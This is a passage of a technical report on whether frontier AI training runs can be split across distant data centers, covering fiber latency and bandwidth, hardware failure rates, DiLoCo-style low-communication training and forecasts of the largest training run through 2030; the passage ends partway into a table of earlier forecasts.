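To test whether distance would prevent a very large training run, Epoch AI designed one that uses 10 gigawatts of facility power. The design places data centers near 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and connects the data centers with a 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber. The sites would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia GB200-generation chips, or 9.3 million H100e, more than six times the computing capacity Colossus 2 had in November 2026.

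At 30% utilization, these chips could perform 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4. The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, with 4 trillion active for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. The design assumes that the whole run is pretraining, which is the hardest kind of training to spread across sites. A real run would probably use much of its compute to generate data and RL attempts, which developers can spread out more easily.

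| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion per batch | 1.8 million |
| Time per step | 100 days ÷ 1.8 million | 4.8 seconds |
| Latency | 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km | 24 milliseconds |
| Size of the gradient | 72 trillion parameters × 16 bits | 1.15 petabits |
| Time to send it | 1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second | about 190 milliseconds |
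| Whole exchange | latency + sending time | about 220 milliseconds |

In each training step, exchanging gradients between sites takes less than 5% as long as the computation, so it would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because chips calculate the gradient for a model's last layers first, and the sites can exchange that part while the chips work on the earlier layers.

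Patel and colleagues were more pessimistic about distance. They calculated that a signal takes 43 milliseconds to cross the United States and return, and thought this delay would be hard to overcome in ordinary synchronous training. It would be hard to overcome if the sites had to exchange data many times a second, but with one exchange every 4.8 seconds, the delay is less than 1% of the step.

The network is also cheap compared with the sites it connects. Epoch AI estimates about $290 million for the fiber, mostly for installing it underground, and $120 million for switches. The $410 million total is less than 0.2% of the cost of the sites, which need about $90 billion of buildings and $150 billion of servers.

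That estimate leaves out the transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back at the ends of each fiber. At 800 gigabits per second each, the 23 links would need about 345,000 of them. If a long-distance transceiver costs $10,000, the transceivers would add about $3.5 billion, far more than everything else in the network. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that Microsoft had signed more than $10 billion of deals with fiber companies to connect its data centers, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Even $10 billion would be about 4% of the cost of the buildings and servers in the 10-gigawatt design.

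### Which assumption fails first

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the run's computing time at 100 days. The last column assumes the chips sit idle during every exchange.

| Change to the design | Time per step | Exchange time | Added to the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 seconds | 0.22 seconds | 5% |
| Network twice as long | 4.8 seconds | 0.24 seconds | 5% |
| Batch of 550 million tokens | 2.4 seconds | 0.22 seconds | 9% |
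| Batch of 63 million tokens | 0.27 seconds | 0.22 seconds | 79% |
| Twice as many parameters, with the same number active | 4.8 seconds | 0.41 seconds | 9% |
| Ten times as many parameters, with the same number active | 4.8 seconds | 1.9 seconds | 41% |
| Bandwidth of 1 petabit per second | 4.8 seconds | 1.2 seconds | 25% |
| Bandwidth of 0.4 petabits per second | 4.8 seconds | 2.9 seconds | 61% |

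Batch size is the most serious weakness among the assumptions about the network, because money can't fully make up for a small batch. DeepSeek's largest batch for V3 was 63 million tokens, and with batches that small the run would take almost 80% longer. With batches below about 110 million tokens, latency alone would exceed 5% of each step, however much fiber the developer laid. A 63-million-token batch would also cause trouble on a single campus, because it would give each of the 3.7 million chips only 17 tokens, too little work to keep it busy.

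A developer can solve the bandwidth problem by buying more equipment. Most of the cost of fiber is digging, so doubling the bandwidth would add only about $150 million for fiber and switches, plus the cost of more transceivers. Doubling the bandwidth would also cancel out the effect of doubling the model's parameters.

Model size matters most for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many specialized groups of parameters, called experts, and use only a few for each token. The sites must exchange gradients for all of the parameters, so adding experts increases the traffic without lengthening the computation. Li and colleagues found that pipeline parallelism can work better in that case. Each site holds different layers of the model and passes its intermediate results to the next site, and this traffic doesn't grow with the number of experts.

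A test used 128 H100s in two clusters, joined by links with a sixteenth of the bandwidth the chips could have used. Splitting the layers between the clusters was 49% faster than splitting the data for a model with 128 experts, but splitting the data was 28% faster for a smaller model without experts. Both models were tiny compared with frontier models, but the results suggest that splitting the data may not be the best choice for the sparse model in Epoch AI's design.

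Lost data can also slow training. Epoch AI assumes that sites resend only the missing piece, which would add about a millisecond to each exchange. Li and colleagues simulated a training run on 100,000 chips in which the network lost 0.02% of its packets (the small units in which networks send data). Raising the latency of a link from 50 to 1,000 microseconds made each step 1.3 times as long, compared with 1.07 times without losses. The longer latency corresponds to about 200 kilometers of fiber, close to the average distance between neighboring sites in the 10-gigawatt ring. The simulated sender resent everything after a lost packet, so losses should slow training less on a network that resends only what is missing.

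### Failures at this scale

Hardware failures would stop the 10-gigawatt run before a slow network did, unless developers learn to recover from them much faster. OpenAI calls synchronous pretraining a "failure amplifier" because one broken part can hold up every chip in the job, and larger jobs have more parts that can break.

The best figures come from *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025), Google's report on its 2025 model of the same name. Hardware failures interrupted training several times an hour. The system dropped the affected group of chips and continued with the others. Each interruption lasted tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more under Google's earlier method. The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing, and quick recoveries accounted for about half of the remaining 6.6%.

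Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, give the run's goodput as 93%, compared with 97% for the first Gemini, which Google trained at a smaller scale. Even 93% may be too high, because about 4.5% of the steps the chips computed were repeats or steps that engineers later undid. Excluding those steps, the chips spent about 89% of the time on useful work.

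Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 2.5 used between 18,000 and 180,000 chips. The 10-gigawatt design has at least 20 times as many. If interruptions increased in proportion and each still lasted as long, quick recoveries would take up about two-thirds of the run instead of 3.3%. To cut that to 5%, developers would have to make recovery more than ten times faster or failures that much rarer.

A single campus with 3.7 million chips would have nearly the same problem, so this is mainly an argument against very large synchronous runs, wherever the chips are. Using several sites adds the risk of a broken link but limits the damage from a local power cut. If the smallest site in the design lost power, the other 22 would still have about 97% of the chips and could continue by redividing each batch among themselves. The developer could also stop requiring all sites to stay in step, an approach that Google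 DeepMind (2026) has tested.

### Runs that have used more than one data center

Developers have disclosed several frontier runs across multiple data centers or clusters, though they seldom give the distances between them. Google first did so for Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023. According to *Gemini* (2023), the run combined superpods, which are groups of TPU v4 chips with very fast internal links, in several data centers. Google divided the model among the chips inside each superpod and used synchronous data parallelism between superpods. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said the training used "multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites", according to *multicluster training*, a page of collected notes.

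For Gemini 2.5, Google again used synchronous data parallelism across several data centers, this time with groups of 8,960 chips. Epoch AI suspects the chips were in two to four neighboring buildings, possibly all in New Albany, Ohio. If so, the run took place on one campus, as this report defines the term.

Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building, but it pretrained Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips in several buildings. Li and colleagues report that Meta has run jobs of this size with high utilization ever since. Only 11.3% of the network traffic passed between buildings. Latency between the buildings was near the bottom of the range for buildings tens to hundreds of kilometers apart, so they were probably fairly close together.

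OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters because no single cluster had enough compute. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said so in an interview quoted in *GPT 4.5*. One campus can contain several clusters, though, so the remark doesn't show that OpenAI connected distant sites.

In a published test, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips in one Oracle data center near Chicago, then on the same number of chips split between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away. Throughput across the two sites was over 96% of the single-site level, and utilization fell only from 51% to 49%.

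To reduce long-distance traffic, the chips at each site first combined their gradients. The sites then exchanged the combined results in chunks while the chips kept computing. The test confirms that sites a thousand kilometers apart can train synchronously with little slowdown. But it used less than a thousandth as many chips as the 10-gigawatt design, so it provides little evidence about failures at that scale.

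It also suggests a small correction to the latency calculation. A signal's round trip between the sites took 21 milliseconds, about twice what the straight-line distance implies, probably because the fiber took a longer route and the equipment added delays. Doubling the latency in Epoch AI's design would add only 24 milliseconds to each exchange.

### Networks that could support larger runs

Microsoft has built the best-known long-distance network for training. In November 2025 it announced that it had connected its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which GeekWire describes as roughly 700 miles apart. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the two campuses will work together on single training jobs, and that others will join them. The announcement is evidence of Microsoft's plans rather than of a completed run. It doesn't name a model that Microsoft or OpenAI had trained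 across both campuses, and Microsoft didn't declare the Wisconsin data center complete and in operation until June 2026, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026).

Microsoft's *Infinite scale* reports that the company added over 120,000 "fiber miles" in a year. Telecom companies usually count each strand in a cable separately. If Microsoft does the same, the ring in the 10-gigawatt design would need about 720,000 fiber miles, which would take six years to build at Microsoft's pace. According to *multicluster training*, Microsoft said in 2025 that its AI network supported up to 400 terabits per second, a fifteenth of the bandwidth of one link in the design.

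A run in 2027 would need much less. By the last section's estimate, OpenAI might want 1.5 to 1.8 million H100e for a run in late 2027. Fairwater Atlanta and the first two buildings in Wisconsin should together provide about 1.67 million, if Microsoft lets OpenAI use all of them. Suppose OpenAI trains for 130 days on 1.6 million H100e at 30% utilization, and keeps the design's proportions between active parameters, total parameters and tokens.

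| | 10-gigawatt design | Possible OpenAI run in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Run size | 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP | 1.1 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP |
| Total parameters | 72 trillion | 34 trillion |
| Training tokens | 2,000 trillion | 940 trillion |
| Critical batch size | 1.1 billion tokens | 750 million tokens |
| Time per step | 4.8 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Exchange time at 400 terabits per second | 2.9 seconds | 1.4 seconds |

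The smaller run has longer steps and less data to exchange. If computing and communication did not overlap, the exchange would add about 15%, or 20 days, to the run. Overlap could eliminate much of that delay, and a link of 1 petabit per second would reduce it to about 6% even without overlap. The main uncertainty is whether 400 terabits per second is the capacity of a single connection or of the whole network. If the link between Wisconsin and Atlanta had only a quarter of that capacity, the exchange would take 5.5 seconds and the case for a joint run would be much weaker.

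Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026) write in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* that Google can connect 134,000 of its newest training chips in one data center, or more than a million across several sites, into a single training cluster. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026) add in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* that traffic between sites travels over a separate network, which Google also uses to reach storage. Like Microsoft's announcement, these April 2026 posts describe what the equipment can support and don't disclose a particular run.

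The claim is more believable because some of Google's sites are close together. Patel and colleagues described three Google sites around Omaha and Council Bluffs that are about 15 miles apart, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln. Light crosses 50 miles of fiber in less than half a millisecond. In 2024, Patel and colleagues expected the four sites to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026.

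Smaller customers can now rent linked sites too. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, reports that a cloud company is renting out two data centers 83 kilometers apart as a single cluster. Only 12 strands of fiber connect them, but the commercial launch suggests that companies smaller than Google can now link sites.

### Whether to build larger campuses or link sites first

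Epoch AI gives the extra work of building in many places as one reason to build larger campuses first. Fiber between states needs permits along the whole route, and each site has its own regulators and needs skilled workers and materials nearby.

A developer with millions of chips already pays many of these costs. OpenAI and Anthropic use many campuses because no single one could hold their fleets, so the extra work of linking them is mainly in the network and the training software. Some of the fiber also exists already. Microsoft, for example, repurposed cables it had acquired years earlier.

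It is harder to dismiss the worry that a new training method might need faster links than distant sites can provide. For now, the growth of RL and synthetic data suits training across linked sites. If new methods did need faster links, a developer with several medium-sized campuses would be worse off than a rival with one very large campus.

The main reason to link campuses early is to save time. The size of the largest campus has doubled about every seven months, so linking two campuses of equal size gives a developer about seven months of growth at once. Linking also makes the developer less dependent on any one construction schedule. An eight-month delay at Fairwater Wisconsin would matter less if OpenAI could use Atlanta and Abilene in the meantime.

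Power is the other reason to split a run across campuses. Mark Russinovich, a senior engineer at Microsoft, told the company's news site that training now needs several data centers, and Microsoft says it had to put them far apart because of land and power. In a 2025 study summarized by Epoch AI, Norris and colleagues found that the US grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centers if they reduced their power use for about 22 hours a year. A run on linked sites could accommodate these reductions by giving an affected site a smaller share of each batch during those hours.

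Linking sites doesn't add chips to a developer's fleet. The chips at the second campus would otherwise be serving customers or running experiments, so a link helps only if the developer wants more chips for one run than its largest campus can provide. OpenAI and Anthropic will probably reach that point in 2027. Fiber takes time to permit and install, so they or their cloud suppliers have good reason to prepare the links before then.

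A forecaster can reasonably assume that from 2027 a leading developer could use two to four campuses for one run, with utilization 5% to 15% lower. Google could probably do so already. Synchronous runs across dozens of sites are less certain, because they depend on critical batch sizes continuing to grow and on much faster recovery from failures.

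## Training across sites that synchronize rarely

A developer without fast links between its campuses can let each campus train separately for a while and combine the results only occasionally. The best-known way to do this is DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of the same name. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
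2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a set number of steps, often 30 to 500, without contacting the others.
3. Each site sends the net change in its parameters since the start of the round.
4. A second algorithm, the outer optimizer, averages these changes, updates the shared model and sends it back to every site.

If θ stands for the model's parameters, the outer optimizer calculates:

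**Δ = average over all sites of (θ<sub>old</sub> − θ<sub>site</sub>)**

**v<sub>new</sub> = 0.9 × v<sub>old</sub> + Δ**

**θ<sub>new</sub> = θ<sub>old</sub> − η × (Δ + 0.9 × v<sub>new</sub>)**

The momentum *v* is a running total of past changes that gives less weight to older rounds, and η sets how far the model moves each round. Suppose a parameter starts at 5.0 and two sites change it to 4.8 and 4.6. Then Δ is 0.3, and a plain average would give 4.7. If *v* was 0.2 and η is 0.6, the outer optimizer moves the parameter to 4.56 because earlier rounds moved it in the same direction.

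Synchronizing rarely saves a lot of bandwidth. In the possible 34-trillion-parameter OpenAI run from the last section, each exchange over a link of 100 terabits per second would take about 5.5 seconds. Exchanging after every nine-second step would make the run 60% longer, but exchanging after every 30 steps would make it only 2% longer.

### How much quality the method costs

The 2023 paper reported that, on small models, eight workers matched synchronous training while communicating 500 times less. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, trained models of 35 million to 10 billion parameters with synchronous training and with DiLoCo, using 30 local steps per round for DiLoCo. They compared the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. With eight copies of the model, DiLoCo's loss was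 3.9% higher than synchronous training's for the smallest model, but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion parameters.

A difference in loss is easier to interpret as a difference in compute, so the last column below converts it using the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to their synchronous runs.

| Copies of the model | Parameters | Loss, compared with synchronous training | Compute needed for equal loss |
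|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 billion | 0.19% lower | 4% less |
| 4 | 10 billion | 0.29% higher | 6% more |
| 8 | 2.4 billion | 1.1% higher | 25% more |

A single copy trained with the outer optimizer did just as well as two copies, so the gain with two copies came from the optimizer, not from splitting the run. Four copies needed about 10% more compute than that single copy.

Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to synchronous training as models grow, which was clearly true up to 2.4 billion parameters. With four copies of the model, however, the gap between the two methods then stopped shrinking. It was 0.26% at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27% at 4 billion and 0.29% at 10 billion. The settings for the two largest models came from a formula instead of a search, which may have hurt their results.

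Adding many more sites raises the loss considerably. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports tests of DiLoCo with up to 128 workers on a model of 178 million parameters. At 128 workers, the loss was 16.5% higher than with synchronous training, and a better way of combining the workers' changes reduced the gap only to about 10%.

The problem arises partly because each site sees only a fraction of the batch, which makes its steps noisier. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) shows mathematically, for a simplified version of DiLoCo, that several workers produce more noise than one with the same total batch size. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) attributes the rest of the problem to the optimizer inside each site, which rescales these noisy steps before the sites average them.

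Longer rounds can also increase prediction error. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), which covers models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, DiLoCo's perplexity (another measure of prediction error) was 18.7 with 100 local steps per round, 22.7 with 500 and 28.2 with 1,000. These models trained on only 10 billion tokens, so the longest rounds left few chances to synchronize. Even so, cutting communication 500-fold without increasing prediction error looks harder than it did in 2023.

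DiLoCo helps with batch size, the most serious weakness of synchronous training over long distances. The best total batch for eight copies of the model is about twice as large as for one, according to a formula fitted by Charles and colleagues.

### Removing the wait

Ordinary DiLoCo still makes every site wait at the end of a round, so one broken site can stop the whole run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a version without this wait. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains continuously without waiting for the others. A separate program called the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors, keeps the shared model.

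The syncer divides the model into 24 fragments. At each step it collects one fragment from the learners, combines their versions and sends back the result while they keep training. Every fragment is therefore at most a few dozen steps out of date. The syncer can proceed with a version from just one learner, but it waits briefly for more if network timing allows.

Learners that have done more work count for more:

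**weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)**

If two learners have each taken four steps, and one has processed 8 million tokens and the other 4 million, the first has four times the weight. A failed learner has a weight of zero. When it returns, it copies the current model from a healthy learner while the rest of the system continues training.

Two runs with the same data can produce different models because the timing of messages and failures affects the result. The team therefore logs these events so engineers looking for a bug can replay a run exactly.

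### Real runs and simulations

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a Google DeepMind blog post, announced the results in April 2026. The headline figures come from different kinds of tests.

| Measure | Decoupled DiLoCo | Synchronous training | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second | More than 20 times faster | | Real run across four US regions |
| Average benchmark score | 64.1% | 64.4% | Real models, with simulated failures |
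| Bandwidth for eight data centers | 0.84 gigabits per second | 198 gigabits per second | Simulation |
| Goodput with frequent failures | 88% | 27% | Simulation |

In the real run, the Decoupled DiLoCo team trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners spread across the Midwest, the South, the West and the Great Plains. Training was about as fast as with all the learners in one data center. The comparison with synchronous training is less informative, because the team gave that method no extra bandwidth. The paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", since a developer planning a large synchronous run would arrange faster links in advance.

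The bandwidth simulation assumes a 5-billion-parameter model, one-second steps and chips that compute 95% of the time. A factor of four in the bandwidth savings comes from sending each number in 4 bits instead of 16. Without that compression, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3 gigabits per second. In a smaller model, compressing to 4 bits raised the loss by only 0.09%, but compressing to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

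A frontier model would need far more than 0.84 gigabits per second. For the 34-trillion-parameter run, sending one fragment every nine seconds takes about 2.5 terabits per second at 16 bits, or 0.6 at 4 bits. Even the higher rate is less than 1% of the 400 terabits per second that Microsoft has reported for its AI network.

The benchmark averages match the paper's results for a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. The difference of 0.3 points is about as large as the variation among the team's synchronous runs, so it is probably noise. After identical post-training, the Decoupled DiLoCo model scored higher than the synchronous model in mathematics (35.4% against 23.8%) and lower on a test of knowledge (18.6% against 21.4%). The team cites a contrary result from *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), where a DiLoCo model was already worse than a synchronously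 trained one after pretraining and post-training didn't close the gap.

### Why the goodput baseline is 27% or 58%

The goodput figures assume 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so some chip fails every 26 seconds. With the simplest kind of synchronous training, each failure stops the whole run, and goodput is 27%. The blog post uses this baseline. The paper also reports 58% goodput for an elastic system like the one Google used for Gemini 2.5, which pauses briefly and then continues without the affected chips.

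| Simulated chips | Synchronous, not elastic | Synchronous, elastic | Decoupled DiLoCo, eight learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

Google already uses elastic training, so 58% is the fairer baseline. Against that baseline, Decoupled DiLoCo gets about 1.5 times as much useful work from the same chips, rather than over three times as much.

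The team chose the failure rate arbitrarily, but it seems realistic. At that rate, the chips that trained Gemini 2.5 would have failed between 2 and 21 times an hour, which fits the interruptions that Google reported. The simulation is less reliable for a million chips, because the team used only on the order of a thousand real chips and reduced the batch size to imitate the loss of the others.

Decoupled DiLoCo gives the rule of thumb that a run with several independent learners has about the same goodput as a synchronous run the size of one learner. The 10-gigawatt design in the last section had 3.7 million chips at 23 sites, or about 160,000 per site. If each site were a learner, goodput would be close to 88%, whereas an elastic synchronous run on all 3.7 million chips would fall below 40%. But training 23 separate copies of the model would reduce its quality.

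### Idle and mixed chips

Decoupled DiLoCo could also let a training run use chips that serve customers by day and are free at night. To test this, the team trained a 2-billion-parameter model with four permanent learners and added others for half of the run, measured by computation.

Training with Decoupled DiLoCo took 75% as long with four extra learners as without them, and 62% as long with twelve. Benchmark scores stayed about the same. In the synchronous version, four extra learners gave no speedup, because the run had to pause while they received the model. The Decoupled DiLoCo times are almost exactly what perfect use of the extra chips would give, so they are probably calculated rather than measured.

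The team also trained on two generations of Google's TPU chips at once. The slowest learners were 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added a further 10% variation in speed.

| How long the syncer waits | Goodput | Text benchmarks | Vision benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| For all eight learners | 84% | 54.4% | 37.6% |
| For one learner | 100% | 51.4% | 25.7% |
| For one learner, then briefly for others | 100% | 55.3% | 37.0% |

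The brief wait recovered almost all of the lost quality without leaving chips idle. This could help a developer such as Anthropic that uses several kinds of chip, although the test used only two kinds, both from one company.

### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Some parts of a training run hardly need fast links between sites. In reinforcement learning, chips at one site can generate attempts at problems while chips at another use those attempts to update the model. The first site sends mostly text, which needs little bandwidth. If it generates 100 million tokens a second at four bytes each, sending them takes only 3.2 gigabits per second.

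The updated model has to be sent the other way, but not after every step. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), developers often let the model that generates attempts fall two to five steps behind the latest version. Sending all 34 trillion parameters at 8 bits each would take about four and a half minutes over a one-terabit-per-second link, and the distant site could keep using the old version while it waited. In pretraining, by contrast, every site changes all the parameters, and the sites have to reconcile those changes.

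The company Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, which coordinated more than 800 computers to train a model of 32 billion parameters. Generating attempts took four times as much compute as training on them. If a frontier run spent half its chip time on reinforcement learning and had the same ratio, 40% of the run could take place at other sites. Attempts from an old version of the model become less useful as the model changes, which limits this approach. Prime Intellect went back to a centralized system for its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, so distributing the work isn't always worthwhile.

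Generating synthetic data across sites is easier still. The model that generates the data usually doesn't change, so each site needs only one copy of it and can work for weeks without communicating with the others.

### Models trained over the internet

Several groups have used related methods to train models on computers in many places, connected over the internet. The table compares their runs with two others. Its training compute estimates are 6 × active parameters × tokens, except for the Grok 4 figure, which comes from Epoch AI.

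| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
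| Marin (not trained over the internet) | 535 billion, 23 billion active | 18 trillion | 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Grok 4 (not trained over the internet) | | | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

Covenant-72B is the largest of the internet runs and used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, alternated between 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of exchanging updates (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Each participant sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096 and saved the rest for later rounds, which cut the traffic 146-fold.

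The stated download limit of 500 megabits per second is hard to reconcile with these figures. Each update was about 2 gigabytes, so downloading 17 of them at that speed would take nine minutes. The actual speed was probably closer to 4 gigabits per second, similar to that in Google's test.

On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as many tokens. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes it as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. Consilience used more than half as much compute as Covenant-72B but scored 24.2%, about what guessing would give on four-choice questions.

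The later internet runs try smaller machines. *Agora* (2026) describes how 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained Pluralis-8B in 40 days, with each contributor holding only part of the model. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports splitting a much larger model among single chips in five US data centers and training it at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. That run lasted two days, long enough to test the system but not the model's quality.

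Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest runs trained over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. Covenant-72B used less than twice as much compute as Consilience, so growth may already have slowed. Even among openly documented projects, a conventional run is larger. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a model with about five times the training compute of Covenant-72B.

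The main obstacle to training over the internet is the supply of chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could have done a training run of about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI thinks internet projects could train much larger models than this but probably won't match the frontier this decade. It also thinks leading companies have little reason to train over the internet, because their own data centers are more efficient. The largest run through 2030 will therefore almost certainly take place on campuses that the developer owns or rents.

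### What remains unproven at frontier scale

Google's largest published DiLoCo tests used about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. On larger models, the penalty for splitting a run could keep shrinking, or it could level off, as the results for four copies tentatively suggest.

Memory is a problem for small participants but not for large campuses. Every DiLoCo site must hold a full copy of the model and the data structures used to train it, which typically take around 16 bytes per parameter. For 72 billion parameters that is about 1.2 terabytes, most of the memory of eight B200s, which is why Covenant-72B required such expensive machines. A 34-trillion-parameter model would need about 540 terabytes, but a campus with 100,000 B200s has more than 30 times as much. *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) shows that splitting the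 model among the chips inside each site can be combined with reduced communication between sites.

Tuning is riskier because a developer can't test its largest run at full size beforehand. Charles and colleagues found that the best outer learning rate, η, depends on the number of sites and the length of a round but barely on model size, so developers can choose it with small experiments. Other settings change as sites join. Lidin and colleagues had to lower η from 1 to 0.65 late in their run because progress had stalled, and they lengthened the training schedule when participation was lower than expected.

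A reasonable estimate is that a run on two to four campuses needs up to 10% more compute to reach the same quality. For eight sites, 25% is a better guess. A developer with good fiber between a few campuses would therefore probably still prefer synchronous training, and would use DiLoCo if the links were slow, there were many sites or the chips often failed.

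## What the assumptions imply for the largest run through 2030

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. If OpenAI had used a fifth of them for one 100-day training run, the run could have reached about 1.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the run | 1.74 million × 20% | 349,000 H100e |
| Peak speed | 349,000 × 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 6.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second |
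| Useful speed | 30% of peak | 2.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second |
| Run size | × 8.64 million seconds | 1.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |

Using 15% of the fleet for 130 days gives almost the same result, 1.7 × 10<sup>27</sup>. That run would have been easier to house than the 20% run, which would have needed 90% of Fairwater Atlanta. Both figures use the fleet's size on the last day of the year. If the 100-day run had ended that day, the fleet would have been about 18% smaller on average during the run, which would have reached 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup>.

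No known run is that large. The largest in Epoch AI's list is still Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. There is little evidence about 2026 runs. Anthropic has reportedly said that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Outside commentators informally estimate that Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud each used about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. But they calculated this from what 300 megawatts of chips could do in three months, which is the same kind of calculation as the one above. The rough agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence of what the companies actually did.

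Better evidence may take a while. *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2025) collects forecasts on whether anyone will publish a model trained with at least 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP before June 2027. The answer will depend on developers' statements or, if there are none, on Epoch AI's estimates, so a developer could pass this threshold without outsiders being able to show it.

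### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were in the 100-day calculation.

| Input | Range | Run size (FLOP) | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the fleet in the run | 5% to 40% | 4.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 3.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 8 |
| Run length | 60 to 180 days | 1.1 to 3.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 3 |
| Utilization | 20% to 40% | 1.2 to 2.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 2 |
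| Precision | 16-bit or 8-bit | 0.9 or 1.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 2 |
| OpenAI's fleet | 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e | 1.3 to 2.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1.75 |

The share of the fleet has the widest range because developers' choices have differed so much. GPT-5 probably occupied less than 10% of OpenAI's fleet, assuming it trained for about 100 days and used its chips as efficiently as GPT-4.5 did. Grok 4 took between 28% and 56% of Colossus. The low end for run length comes from *AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind. It mentions recent reports that frontier training had settled at around two months. The high end is Falcon-180B's 180 days.

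If the errors in these inputs are independent, the share of the fleet accounts for almost two-thirds of the total uncertainty. The size of the fleet accounts for only about 5%, and it has been studied by far the most carefully. Even including or excluding the chips Microsoft uses for itself makes little difference here.

Run length probably matters less than it appears to in the table. If a developer sets aside a fixed share of the year's compute for the run, the run's size doesn't depend on its length, which is why 15% for 130 days and 20% for 100 days gave nearly the same size.

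The fraction of its compute that a developer allocates to one run also matters more than the developer's share of the world's compute. At the end of 2025, the largest of the five leading fleets was 2.8 times the size of the smallest, whereas the highest plausible allocation is eight times the lowest.

The two inputs also change at different speeds. Developers raise their share of world compute through contracts that take years to fulfill, and outsiders can follow much of this in company accounts and satellite images. A developer can change how it allocates that compute within weeks, and outsiders may not notice. If a run turns out to be several times larger than forecasters expected, the most likely reason is that a developer chose to concentrate its chips on that run.

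### How earlier forecasts compare

Four well-known forecasts of the largest run make quite different assumptions, and some of them don't use shares at all.

| Forecast | Developer's share of supply | Part used for one run | Run length | Sites | Largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
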